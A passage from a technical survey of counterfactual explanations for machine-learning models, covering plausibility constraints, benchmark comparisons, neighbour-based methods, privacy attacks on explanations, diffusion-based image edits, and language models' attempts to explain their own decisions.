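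The same weakness makes adversarial examples possible. These are inputs altered very slightly to fool a model, such as a photograph with imperceptible changes that make a classifier mislabel it. The attacker looks for the smallest change that gives a different output, as Wachter's method does. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two formally equivalent and attribute the difference between them to whether the changed features have meaning for people. An applicant understands what $5,000 of savings is but learns nothing from a slightly brighter pixel. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derived limits on how far apart their results can be.

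Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that they still differ in two ways. An adversarial example makes the model's output differ from the true label, while the new output for a counterfactual may well match it. They also differ in how much it matters that the changed input stays close to the original. On this view, an explainer can accept a larger change in return for a more realistic case, and most of the remedies do this.

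### Keeping the search near real data

The simplest remedy is to keep each feature within the range seen in the training data, as Wachter and colleagues did with the diabetes data. This rules out negative ages but not unrealistic combinations of values.

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, add a condition on density, which measures how common cases like the candidate are. They look for the closest input that gets the intended output and is at least as typical of the target class as the median training case. This standard is demanding, since about half of the real cases in that class would fail it. To estimate density, they describe the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. They find the closest acceptable input within each cloud and keep the closest of these. For simple models, including linear ones and decision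 trees, each search has a single lowest point, which an algorithm can find quickly.

Requiring the counterfactuals to be more realistic made the changes much larger. With a linear classifier, the median distance rose from 1.8 to 4.1 on a dataset of iris flowers and from 5.2 to 49.6 on a dataset of wines. With a decision tree that classified breast tumours, it rose from 0.01 to 22.3. On images of handwritten digits, most of the unconstrained counterfactuals still looked like the original digit, as adversarial examples do, while most of the constrained ones looked like the intended digit. Artelt and Hammer judged this by eye and did not ask users.

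They also proved that if a counterfactual must be typical of the target class, every classifier that makes no mistakes has the same one. Such a classifier already gives the intended output for any input typical of that class, so the counterfactual depends only on the data. The results for the iris flowers were similar. Without the typicality constraint, the median distance was 1.8 for the linear classifier and 1.2 for the decision tree, but with it the distance was 4.1 for both. A highly plausible counterfactual may therefore show an applicant what approved customers are like without showing her much about how this bank's model decides.

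Another remedy uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a case into a short code and then reconstructs the case from the code. It reconstructs familiar cases well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the search can add the reconstruction error to the loss as a penalty. Van Looveren and Klaise found that this can fail because the autoencoder learns from all classes together. In one of their examples, a search with this penalty altered a handwritten 5 so that the model classified it as a 3, although it still looked like a 5.

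They therefore added a prototype, an average case for the class the search is heading towards. They compute it by averaging the codes in that class that are most similar to the original's. The loss then includes the distance between the candidate's code and this average. Unless someone specifies a class, the algorithm uses whichever other class has the nearest prototype, so it also chooses the foil. With the prototype, the handwritten 5 became a recognisable 6, although more of the image changed.

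Prototypes also help when the algorithm has access to a model's outputs but not its internal workings. It then has to estimate the gradient by moving each feature slightly up and down and running the model each time, which takes 1,568 runs per step for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. A prototype already gives the search a direction, so the algorithm can drop the prediction term and run the model once per step to check whether the output has changed.

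Some methods search among the codes instead of the original features. CCHVAE, for example, searches a widening region around the original case's code until it finds a code that decodes into a case with a different outcome. It needs no gradients but may have to run the model many times.

Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, returned to density but estimated it with a normalising flow. This is a network that learns a reversible transformation between a simple bell-shaped distribution and the real data. Because the transformation is reversible, the density of any case can be calculated directly, even for data with a complicated shape. Their method, PPCEF, minimises

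distance + λ × (shortfall in probability + shortfall in density)

where λ is very large. If the model needs a probability of just over 50% to approve the applicant and a candidate has 40%, the shortfall in probability is about 0.1. The shortfall in density works the same way, using the median density of the training data as its threshold. Each shortfall is zero once the candidate passes the threshold, so from then on only the distance matters. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses flows to find counterfactuals that remain valid across several versions of a model. This is useful if the bank might update its model before the applicant reapplies.

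Some explanations don't need a realistic contrast case. Wachter and colleagues defend treating features as independent when the purpose is to find mistakes in a person's data, since a clerk can mistype one figure without affecting the rest. A bank's faulty record and the smallest correction to it may both describe a very unusual person. A density constraint, which rules out unusual cases, could then exclude the correction and hide the mistake.

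### How the methods compare

No method did best on every measure in the CEL benchmark, which Furman and colleagues published in July 2026. The main comparison of methods that explain one decision at a time tests seven of them on seven classification datasets. The classifiers were logistic regression, which is linear, and a small neural network. The table summarises the results and adds the benchmark's findings on Wachter's method, which was not among the seven.

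| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | Close cases, in under 1 second | Some cases in regions with little data |
| CADEX, a gradient search adapted from adversarial examples | Closest cases of the seven | Only moderate validity on mixed data, and less plausible cases |
| DiCE | Fewest features changed | Less plausible cases |
| Artelt and Hammer's density constraint | Plausibility built into the search | Least consistent validity |
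| Prototypes | Second-fewest features changed | Slowest, at 474 seconds on average |
| CCHVAE | Near-perfect validity, plausible cases, fastest of the seven at 12 seconds on average | More features changed than by DiCE, prototypes or CADEX |
| PPCEF | Near-perfect validity, plausible cases, second-closest of the seven | More features changed than by DiCE, prototypes or CADEX |
| SACE, which starts from real cases | Best fit with the data | Most distant cases |

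PPCEF and CCHVAE were the best compromise between realism and small changes. They stayed closest to the original cases after CADEX, with high plausibility and almost no failures, but they didn't change the fewest features. Most of the seven methods achieved perfect validity, so validity alone is little help in choosing between them.

PPCEF's plausibility score deserves some caution. The benchmark measured plausibility with a normalising flow, the same kind of model that PPCEF uses in its search. Furman also helped to develop PPCEF. CCHVAE doesn't use a flow, so its good result is more independent of how plausibility was measured.

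Furman and colleagues also tested models that predict a number, such as the strength of concrete. The aim was to raise the prediction by 20% of the full range. Wachter's search was about as accurate as CEARM, the only other method in that comparison. It also produced more plausible cases and took 7 seconds, compared with 70 for CEARM.

Results for the same method vary a lot between studies. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi found that all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid, but in *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) only a third were. DiCE had the best proximity score in the 2026 study, but only because its failed attempts had hardly moved from the original case. Distances are only comparable if researchers leave out the failures, as Panagiotou and Ntoutsi did. The number of changed features also depends on which features are counted. DiCE changed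 the fewest in the CEL benchmark, which counted all features together, but Panagiotou and Ntoutsi found that it changed 89% of the numerical ones.

In 2021, Mazzine and Martens compared ten algorithms on 22 datasets and also found no single best one, so the choice depends on the model and the purpose. *DISCOVER* (2026) points out that many models for tabular data give no useful gradients. A decision tree's output stays the same under most small changes to its input and then jumps, and even a neural network loses its gradients if an earlier step sorts ages into bands. None of these benchmarks measured whether people understand close cases better than plausible ones, so the suggestions below are based only on technical properties.

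| Situation | Method to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer wants a quick answer, and the model has gradients | Wachter's search with MAD scaling | The case may be unrealistic |
| The person is checking her data for mistakes | Wachter's search, without a plausibility constraint | The scaling may point to the wrong feature |
| The person wants several options | DiCE | Some options are further away |
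| The explanation should change few features | DiCE with its restoring step, or FlowCF if most features are numerical | DiCE's cases are less plausible, and about 6% of FlowCF's fail |
| The case must resemble real data, and the model has gradients | PPCEF | It changes more features |
| The case must resemble real data, and the model has no gradients | CCHVAE | It may need many runs of the model |
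| The model is linear or a single decision tree, and the case must meet a fixed density threshold | Artelt and Hammer's constraint | The change can be many times larger |
| The model predicts a number | Wachter's search | The benchmark compared it with only one other method |

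## Building a contrast from real cases

An optimisation method constructs an artificial case and needs extra terms to keep it realistic. The bank could instead search its files for a customer the model approved and show the applicant how she differs from that customer.

### The nearest unlike neighbour

The simplest method shows her the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the closest recorded case with a different outcome. Suppose the bank has two approved customers on file, A and B. As before, $20,000 of salary or $5,000 of savings counts as one unit of distance.

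| Person | Salary | Savings | Score | Distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 | – |
| A | $80,000 | $30,000 | $230,000 | 0.25 + 1.00 = 1.25 |
| B | $120,000 | $24,000 | $240,000 | 2.25 + 0.20 = 2.45 |

A is closer, so the bank would tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with a salary of $80,000 and savings of $30,000. This choice also depends on the scaling. If $2,000 of savings counted as one unit, A and B would both be 2.75 units away.

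Researchers differ on what counts as a different outcome. A customer's file may contain both the model's prediction and what really happened, such as whether the customer repaid the loan. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) uses the prediction. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the recorded label, and prefers real neighbours to constructed cases, which may be unrealistic. But the model might have refused a customer who repaid a loan, and a contrast with that customer would not be valid. *NICE* avoids this by accepting only neighbours for whom the model correctly predicts the other outcome.

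A real neighbour usually differs from the applicant in more ways than are needed to change the decision. Neighbour A earns $5,000 more than she does, but she could have got the loan without the extra income. With fifty features, most of the differences might be irrelevant.

### Copying only what is needed

NICE, short for Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations, shortens the list by copying the neighbour's values into the applicant's file one at a time. It first tries each value separately. With A's salary, the applicant would score $205,000 and the model would still refuse her. With A's savings, she would score exactly $225,000 and get the loan. NICE keeps the savings, the change that raises the score most, and stops because the decision has flipped. The explanation now contains one difference instead of two, and the distance has fallen from 1.25 to 1.00.

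If the decision had not flipped, NICE would have kept the first change and tried adding another. In the worst case, it copies all of the neighbour's values and ends up with the neighbour's record, which the model has already approved. It therefore always finds a valid explanation if the records contain at least one suitable neighbour. Another version picks the change that raises the score most per unit of distance, and a third also takes into account how realistic the mixture is.

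The explanation depends heavily on who is in the records. If A were not on file, B would be the nearest unlike neighbour. Copying B's savings would lower the applicant's score, so NICE would copy B's salary, and the explanation would be that she would have got the loan if she had earned $120,000. That is true, but $100,000 would have been enough. One missing record has changed the advice from savings to salary and set the target $20,000 too high. With the same scaling, Wachter's search would produce a target of about $30,000 in savings whether or not A was on file.

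### Borrowing the difference from another pair

Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, looked for contrast cases that differ from the original in no more than two features, and found that they are rare. In 19 of the 20 widely used datasets they examined, fewer than 1% of the pairs of cases with different outcomes met this limit. Treating nearly equal numbers as the same helps a little. In five datasets where Keane and Smyth did this, an average of about 11% of cases had a suitable contrast case.

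Their method reuses the few good pairs to explain other cases. One of their examples is an app that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Suppose a man who weighs 78 kg drank six units of alcohol in an hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts that he is over the limit. The method then works as follows.

1. It collects pairs of recorded cases that have different outcomes and differ in at most two features. In one pair, both men weigh 80 kg and drank six units on an empty stomach. The man who drank them in an hour was over the limit, and the man who took an hour and a half was under it.
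2. It selects the pair whose over-the-limit member is most similar to the man asking. Suppose this is the pair just described.
3. It keeps the man's own values for every feature on which the pair agrees, and copies the rest from the pair's under-the-limit member. This produces a 78 kg man who drank six units in an hour and a half.
4. It runs the model on the new case. If the model puts this man under the limit, the explanation is ready.
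5. If the model still puts him over, perhaps because he is lighter than the men in the pair, the method tries drinking times from other people who were under the limit. It starts with those most similar to the pair's under-the-limit member. If none of these times changes the outcome, the method fails.

The pair shows which features to change, and every new value comes from a real case. An optimisation method might instead report that a house would sell for more if it had 2.32 bedrooms, an example from *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (Smyth and Keane, 2021).

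In tests on five datasets, the first four steps found an explanation for about 40% of cases, and the fifth raised this to almost 94%. In a dataset of 6,400 wines, only 6% of cases had a good partner to begin with, but the method could explain nearly 90%. The new cases were about 10% further from the originals than the members of natural pairs were from each other. When both the copied and the adapted case were valid, choosing the closer one brought the average distance below that of the natural pairs in all five datasets.

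Smyth and Keane later extended the method to use several nearby pairs. One pair might suggest drinking more slowly and another eating first, so the person can get a choice of explanations. Smyth and Keane also made the validity check stricter for models with more than two outcomes. The first version accepted any change of outcome, but the extended version requires the new case to receive the same outcome as the recorded case that supplied its values.

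With enough pairs, the extended method explained more than 80% of cases in each of ten datasets. This was nearly double the average for a single pair, so the single-pair version must have explained only about half of the cases, far fewer than the 94% in the first test. The stricter check and a cap on the number of stored pairs may explain some of the drop, but the 94% was probably also a favourable result. *NICE* reports that, on 40 datasets, Keane and Smyth's original method explained only 63% of cases when the model was a neural network and 48% when it was a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

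### Why two differences, and which ones

Keane and Smyth limit explanations to two differences. They base this limit on a 1987 study by Douglas Medin and colleagues of how people learn categories, rather than on the limits of working memory, which researchers often use to justify short explanations. In the study, people found unfamiliar items easier to sort when the items differed in a single feature, unless they knew how the features were related. The study was not about explanations, and Keane and Smyth acknowledged that their limit needed more testing with users. Warren and colleagues cite later experiments by Maximilian Förster and colleagues in which people preferred two or three differences. These results support keeping explanations short, but not a strict limit of two differences.

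Warren and colleagues argue that the type of feature matters as well as the number. Their example compares a woman over the alcohol limit with three people under it, with the differences in bold.

| Feature | Woman asking | "Bad" case | "Good" case | "Better" case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 90 kg | 90 kg | **100 kg** | 90 kg |
| Drinking time | 1 hour | **3 hours** | **1.5 hours** | 1 hour |
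| Gender | Female | **Male** | Female | **Male** |
| Stomach | Empty | **Full** | Empty | **Full** |
| Units of alcohol | 5 | **4** | 5 | 5 |
| Prediction | Over | Under | Under | Under |

The "bad" case has four differences, too many to show which ones matter. The "good" and "better" cases have two differences each, numerical in the "good" case and categorical in the "better" case. Warren and colleagues prefer categorical differences because people in an earlier experiment learned more about the model from them, so "better" here means easier to learn from. Only one of the two differences in the "better" case is useful as advice, because the woman can eat before drinking but is unlikely to change her gender.

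Recorded pairs with at least one categorical difference are scarce. Warren and colleagues counted them in seven datasets, ignoring small numerical differences. The table shows the number of these pairs as a percentage of the number of cases in each dataset.

| Dataset | Cases | Categorical features | One difference in total | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol | 4,748 | 2 of 5 | 0.4% | 27.4% | 96.3% |
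| Contraceptive choice | 1,425 | 7 of 9 | 16.6% | 73.7% | 94.5% |
| Heart disease | 303 | 7 of 13 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Horse colic | 300 | 19 of 26 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Credit | 690 | 9 of 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 13 of 20 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Thyroid disease | 2,753 | 22 of 28 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last five datasets contain only four such pairs between them. Having many categorical features doesn't guarantee usable pairs. Such features make up about 78% of the features in both the contraceptive and the thyroid data, but only the contraceptive data contain usable pairs. The blood-alcohol figures look much higher than those of Keane and Smyth, who found that 1.5% of pairs in their version of the data had two differences. This is largely because they divided by the number of possible pairs, about 19 million, instead of the number of cases.

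### Turning numbers into categories

Most datasets lack such pairs, so Warren and colleagues convert numerical differences into categorical ones after finding the contrast case. They tested two ways of doing this.

The first splits each numerical feature at its median. The median weight in the blood-alcohol data is 94 kg, so 90 kg becomes "low" and 100 kg becomes "high". But 100 kg and 115 kg both become "high", so the difference between them disappears. When the method rejected every case that lost a difference this way, it could explain only about 39% of cases across the seven datasets. When it required only one difference to remain, it could explain about 80%.

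The second way labels each value as "higher" or "lower" than the asker's, so every difference is kept. The method generates a set of, say, 20 candidates and favours those with the fewest differences. Among these, it favours the most common direction of change. For example, if drinking time is longer in 15 of the 20 candidates and shorter in five, it favours a longer time.

Warren and colleagues measured the distance to each contrast case relative to the distance between natural pairs. The average was 1.05 for the median split and 0.99 for the higher-or-lower labels, compared with 0.93 and 0.96 for two versions that kept the numbers. Replacing numbers with labels therefore increased the relative distance only slightly. *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), a doctoral thesis, reports that both ways of converting numbers to labels also performed well against other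 leading methods.

Replacing numbers with words loses information, and distance does not capture this loss. If the bank's median savings are $25,000, our applicant has "low" savings and would hear that "high" savings would have got her the loan. But $26,000 counts as high, and the model would still refuse her with that amount. "Higher savings" has the same problem. Both descriptions come from a valid contrast case, but savings that fit them may not be enough for approval. Warren and colleagues recommend categories for people who want a general understanding of a model, such as auditors checking its fairness, and suggest adding the original figures for anyone who needs them, as someone planning how much to save clearly does.

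### Real cases against optimised ones

*NICE* compares ten methods, including four versions of its own, on 200 cases from each of the 40 datasets. All four versions of NICE found an explanation for every case. With a neural network, DiCE found one for 70% of cases and Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method for 77%. NICE took a fraction of a second per case, while DiCE took more than two minutes.

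The test conditions favoured NICE because the researchers ran every method without access to the model's gradients. DiCE and the prototype method can use gradients and are faster with them, and DiCE had perfect validity in Panagiotou and Ntoutsi's tests. The comparison is fairer for models that have no gradients, such as random forests, and the gap in coverage was a little wider for these models.

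Real neighbours used unchanged were the most realistic contrast cases by nearly every measure, though they were often further from the original than optimised cases. Copying only some of a neighbour's values brings the case closer but no longer guarantees that it is realistic. For example, an applicant could gain a neighbour's doctorate without getting older, as happened in some of DiCE's cases. Keane and Smyth's method can produce the same error because it also combines values from different people. It came last for plausibility in the *NICE* comparison, partly because each missing explanation was ranked last.

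Copying fewer features from the neighbour also makes explanations less robust. The researchers checked whether contrast cases found for the neural network were also valid for a random forest trained on the same data. This was true of 94% of the whole neighbours but only 68% of the cases from the NICE version that changes the fewest features. If the bank may update its model, a larger change could therefore be the safer target.

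Gaps in the records limit all these methods. If a bank has rarely lent to young people, a young applicant's nearest approved neighbour may be much older or richer, and NICE may copy values far higher than she needs. Optimisation can find a nearby case even where the bank has no similar customers, but there is then less evidence that the model's prediction for that case is sensible.

### What the explanation reveals about someone else

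A contrast case taken from the records describes a real person. *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (Goethals, 2024) gives the example of Lisa, a single 21-year-old woman from Brussels who earns $50,000. The bank refuses her a loan. Her nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar person in the records who got a loan, is Fiona. The bank therefore tells Lisa that she would have got the loan if she had been three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more.

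Lisa can apply these differences to her own details to get a description of a 24-year-old woman in Antwerp. If she has a list of the people in the bank's data with their ages, genders and cities, she will see that only Fiona fits and learn that Fiona earns $60,000. She will also know that Fiona is single, as she is, because the explanation would have mentioned a different relationship status. Goethals calls this an explanation linkage attack. The list of people may not be hard to get, since voter registers can contain these details. Goethals cites an estimate that postcode, gender and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of Americans.

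The usual protection is k-anonymity, which makes a description vague enough to fit at least *k* people. Goethals applies it by combining Fiona with a similar approved customer, Gina, who is 27 and also lives in Antwerp. The bank would tell Lisa that she needed to be three to six years older, live in Antwerp and earn $60,000. Fiona, Gina and a third woman, Ingrid, all fit that age range and city, so Lisa cannot tell whose income she has learned.

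But the vaguer explanation is no longer reliable. The model in this example would approve a single woman in Antwerp on $60,000 at 24 or 25 but refuse her at 26 or 27, so the explanation is right for only two of the four ages. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports the same trade-off in experiments, where k-anonymity usually protected sensitive information better but made the explanations much less valid, and some attacks still worked. Goethals found that anonymising only the explanations preserves their quality better than anonymising the whole dataset. The loss of quality is greater for minority groups, because fewer people resemble their members.

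*Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often contrast cases reproduce real records, using four datasets on income, credit and reoffending. DiCE's gradient search and Wachter's method produced almost no exact copies. In an income dataset with nine features, each of NICE's cases matched 0.76 training records on average. In a credit dataset with 23 features, NICE produced almost no copies, probably because it had copied only a few values from each neighbouring record.

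Babaei and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could find out if a particular person's record was in the training data. That fact alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the data has a criminal record. The attacker had a collection of contrast cases and a small sample of similar records, but no access to the model. Babaei and colleagues measured how often the attack ranked a record from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing would score 50%. In three of the datasets, the attack never did better than 53%. In the fourth, a set of about 6,000 records used to predict reoffending, it reached 62% with NICE and 69% with Wachter's method. Artificial cases can therefore avoid showing one customer's salary to another and still reveal whose records the bank used.

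## Contrast cases for images and text

A bank's records have separate entries for salary and savings, so a contrast case can change one and leave the other alone. A photograph is made of pixels and a film review is made of words, and a single pixel or word means little to a person. This makes it harder to decide which changes are small and to search for them.

### Why small distances mislead

A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, here from 0 to 255. Raising every value by one adds up to a distance of 49,152, but nobody would notice the difference. Giving the person in the picture a smile might change 5% of the pixels by an average of 15 levels per colour. That is a distance of only about 36,900, although everyone would see the smile. An adversarial example may change the classifier's answer with a shorter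 distance than either of these and no visible change to the picture.

Counting changed words has the same problem. Adding one word to "The film was good" gives "The film was not good," which means the opposite, while replacing two words gives "The movie was great," which means nearly the same. A common measure of closeness divides the number of edits by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from one. If edits and length are counted in words, the reversed sentence scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.80 and the paraphrase scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.50.

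Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, argue that no single distance captures how similar two texts are, so they also compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning. But embeddings can miss the differences that change a model's verdict. When a large model edited film reviews to reverse their sentiment, the edited reviews scored about 0.97 out of 1 for similarity to the originals, although most of the edits changed the model's verdict.

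### Searching inside an image generator

Most methods for images use a generative model, a network that has learned to produce new pictures like those it was trained on, rather than editing pixels directly. Some generative models build each picture from a short code, as the autoencoders described earlier do. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) outlines how a search can use the classifier's gradients to adjust this code, which the generative model then turns back into a picture. Because the model has learned to produce realistic pictures, the change is more likely to be something visible, such as a smile, than invisible noise.

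However, adjusting the code to add a smile might also change the person's hair. *LeapFactual* (2025) points out that ordinary generative models mix the features that distinguish the classes with all the others. Generators that keep the two kinds of features separate need retraining for every new classifier.

Most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. DiME makes a counterfactual by adding some noise to the original picture and then removing it, using the classifier's gradients to steer each step towards the other class. It edits the noisy picture instead of a code. *DocVCE* (2025) combines the two approaches for scanned documents by adding and removing noise in a compressed code.

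The classifier learned from clean pictures, so its gradients are unreliable on noisy ones. DiME solves this by running the remaining denoising steps every time it needs a clean picture, which is slow. A faster successor estimates the clean picture in one step, but less accurately. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) also found in *MaskDiME* that earlier methods often scattered their edits across the picture, which makes it hard to tell which part explains the decision. Their method uses the one-step estimate but restricts each edit to the pixels that most affect the classifier. It ran more than 30 times faster than DiME.

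### One method step by step

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the amount of noise constant instead of removing it gradually. Suppose a classifier labels a face "not smiling" and the foil is "smiling". FiRe then works as follows.

1. It mixes the picture with random noise, in a ratio of 60% picture to 40% noise.
2. It calculates which pixels most affect the classifier's score for "smiling". It takes the top 5%, keeps the largest connected patch of them and widens this patch slightly.
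3. It adjusts the noisy picture inside the patch to raise the score for "smiling". The loss also penalises visible differences from the original. Patches from earlier rounds stay open to editing, and everything outside them returns to its starting state.
4. A generative network predicts a clean picture from the noisy one in a single step.
5. FiRe pastes the current patch of the clean picture into the original photograph, blending the edges.
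6. The classifier judges the result. If it gives "smiling" a probability of at least 85%, FiRe stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2, for up to 15 rounds in total.

The table shows how several versions of the method performed on the smile task. The realism score compares the edited pictures with real ones, and lower is better. The last column gives the average number of facial attributes that changed.

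| Version | Decisions changed | Realism score | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round only | 42% | 27.4 | 3.4 |
| 15 rounds, removing noise gradually | 90% | 31.5 | 3.0 |
| 15 rounds at constant noise, no patch | 95% | 19.1 | 3.0 |
| Patch added | 99.9% | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Step size adapted to progress | 99.9% | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Stops once the probability reaches 85% | 99.9% | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Restricting the edits to a patch helped most with realism. Stopping early didn't affect how often the decision changed, but it made the pictures more realistic and led to fewer unnecessary changes. FiRe changed only 87% of decisions with 20% noise. Raising the noise to 60% changed nearly all of them but made the pictures look less realistic.

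Edits like these can reveal a classifier that relies on the wrong thing. In chest X-rays, FiRe changed the classifier's decision every time by removing a pacemaker. A pacemaker is a possible shortcut, meaning a visible cue that a diagnostic model could use instead of signs of disease. A doctor who saw that the pacemaker was missing from the contrast case would have reason to suspect that the classifier was using this shortcut.

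Some of what the viewer sees comes from the method and not from the classifier. Zeng and colleagues set the patch size for each task, at 5% of pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 20% for pacemakers, so a small edit does not prove that the classifier relies on a small area. The generator also fills in whatever usually goes with a smile, whether or not the classifier uses it. The quality measures were all automatic, so they do not show whether people understood the classifier better.

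*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) describes a method that instead lets the user switch named concepts on and off, so the change has a label that a person can read. But the classifier is part of the generative model, so the method does not directly explain a separate classifier that is already in use.

### Editing text until the label changes

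A search for a contrast case cannot move gradually from "dull" to "gripping", because there are no words a tenth of the way between them. Methods for text therefore propose whole edits and test each one. For example, if a classifier labels the sentence "The movie was dull and far too long" negative, a method might replace "dull" with "gripping" and check whether the label changes.

| Edited sentence | Word edits | Label |
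|---|---|---|
| The film was dull and much too long | 2 | Negative |
| The movie was gripping and far too long | 1 | Negative |
| The movie was gripping and never too long | 2 | Positive |
| The movie was a joy from start to finish | 6 | Positive |

The last two edits are valid, but the third row is more informative. Together with the second row, it shows that the complaint about length was enough to keep the label negative. The last row replaces everything the reviewer said about the film, so it does not show which words mattered.

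Language models can write such edits, but their first attempt often fails. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, developed iFlip, in which a language model writes an edit and the classifier labels it. If the label is the intended one, iFlip stops. Otherwise, the language model receives its failed attempt with feedback and revises it.

Suppose the first attempt is "The movie was gripping and far too long". iFlip can give three kinds of feedback:

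- the classifier's confidence, such as a 60% probability for its label
- the words that affected the classifier most, perhaps "far" and "long"
- a written criticism, such as a remark that the sentence still complains about the length.

The first two come from the classifier, and the language model writes the criticism itself. With any of them, the next attempt might be "The movie was gripping and never too long", which succeeds.

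Wang and colleagues compared iFlip with three earlier methods. FIZLE prompts a language model for a minimal edit. CGG's prompt also lists the words that matter most. Causal What-Ifs has the model revise its edit repeatedly without outside feedback, even after it finds a valid one. The table shows how often each method changed the classifier's label when the largest of three language models, with 70 billion parameters, wrote the edits. In the sentence-pair task, the classifier predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

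| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Sentence pairs, first edited | Sentence pairs, second edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 89% | 53% | 31% | 27% |
| FIZLE | 92% | 42% | 40% | 53% |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92% | 64% | 37% | 42% |
| iFlip with written criticism | over 99% | 90% | 57% | 68% |
| iFlip with all three kinds of feedback | 100% | 98% | 59% | 60% |

Averaged over all the language models and tasks, iFlip's success rate was 78.8% higher, in relative terms, than that of the earlier methods, and its edits were 4.95% less similar to the originals. The drop in similarity was larger for news, where iFlip with all three kinds of feedback scored 0.46, compared with about 0.70 for CGG and FIZLE.

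Much of the improvement seems to come from testing and retrying, and less from the feedback. With the smallest language model and no feedback, iFlip changed 74% of the news labels, compared with 51% for the best earlier method. Feedback about randomly chosen words raised iFlip's rate to 79%, close to the 80% it reached with the best genuine feedback. When iFlip edited the first sentence of a pair, random feedback worked better than every genuine kind. Stopping at the first success also matters, because further revisions sometimes undid a valid edit.

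Three people rated edits of ten news articles on a six-point scale. iFlip with written criticism scored 5.1 for how fully its edits explained the decision, compared with 3.3 for FIZLE and 2.8 for CGG. The scores, in the same order, were 5.1, 2.9 and 2.7 for overall satisfaction and 4.8, 3.4 and 2.8 for feasibility. The raters agreed fairly well, but three people and ten articles are too few to support firm conclusions. The raters also did not have to predict the classifier's other decisions, so the scores do not measure how well they understood it.

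### Asking a language model about its own answers

When a language model itself makes the decision, a user can ask it what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. Its explanation is that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110.

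The user can easily check this statement by opening a new conversation, entering the man's details with a blood pressure of 110 and asking for a prediction. If the answer is "low risk", the counterfactual is valid. The conversation has to be new because the original contains the model's first answer, which could influence the second.

Checking whether the change is the smallest possible takes more work. Mayne and colleagues used three simple tasks with two to four features: predicting whether someone's income exceeds $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. They ran seven models on every combination of feature values, roughly 1,600 to 1,920 per task, to find each model's decision boundary and compare each counterfactual with the closest one that changed the model's prediction.

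| Result | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest one |
|---|---|---|
| Valid on the income task, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Exactly the smallest change, average of all models and tasks | 3% | 15% |
| Valid for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 100% | About 40% |
| Average excess distance of o3's valid cases on the house task | 42% of the maximum | 1% of the maximum |

The models changed either far too much or too little. When o3 had to describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such a house crosses the boundary, but the user learns almost nothing from it about where the boundary is. When the models tried to make the smallest change, most of their edits did not change the prediction.

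Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler reasons for these failures. Random variation explains little, since 91% of one model's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the task. Difficulty with the distance measure doesn't explain o3's failures, because o3 picked the closest of four cases every time in a separate test. They found that another model made no attempt in its reasoning to predict its own answers, and treated the decision as if some other system had made it. Instructions to predict its own behaviour raised the share of its counterfactuals that were valid only from 21% to 23%.

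### What later tests found

Larger models are better at editing a text so that their own label for it changes. Kalyvas and colleagues tested this on ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%, averaged over three ways of asking. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points. These high success rates do not contradict the finding that valid edits tend to be too large, because the models are no newer than the ones Mayne and colleagues tested, and nobody knows the smallest possible edit to a film review.

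Kalyvas and colleagues also found that an edit can look better but be less reliable. In one condition, the model first listed the words behind its decision and then changed only those. For the largest Qwen model, this brought its edits to film reviews closer to the passages people had marked as important, but the share of edits that changed its label fell from 94% to 83%.

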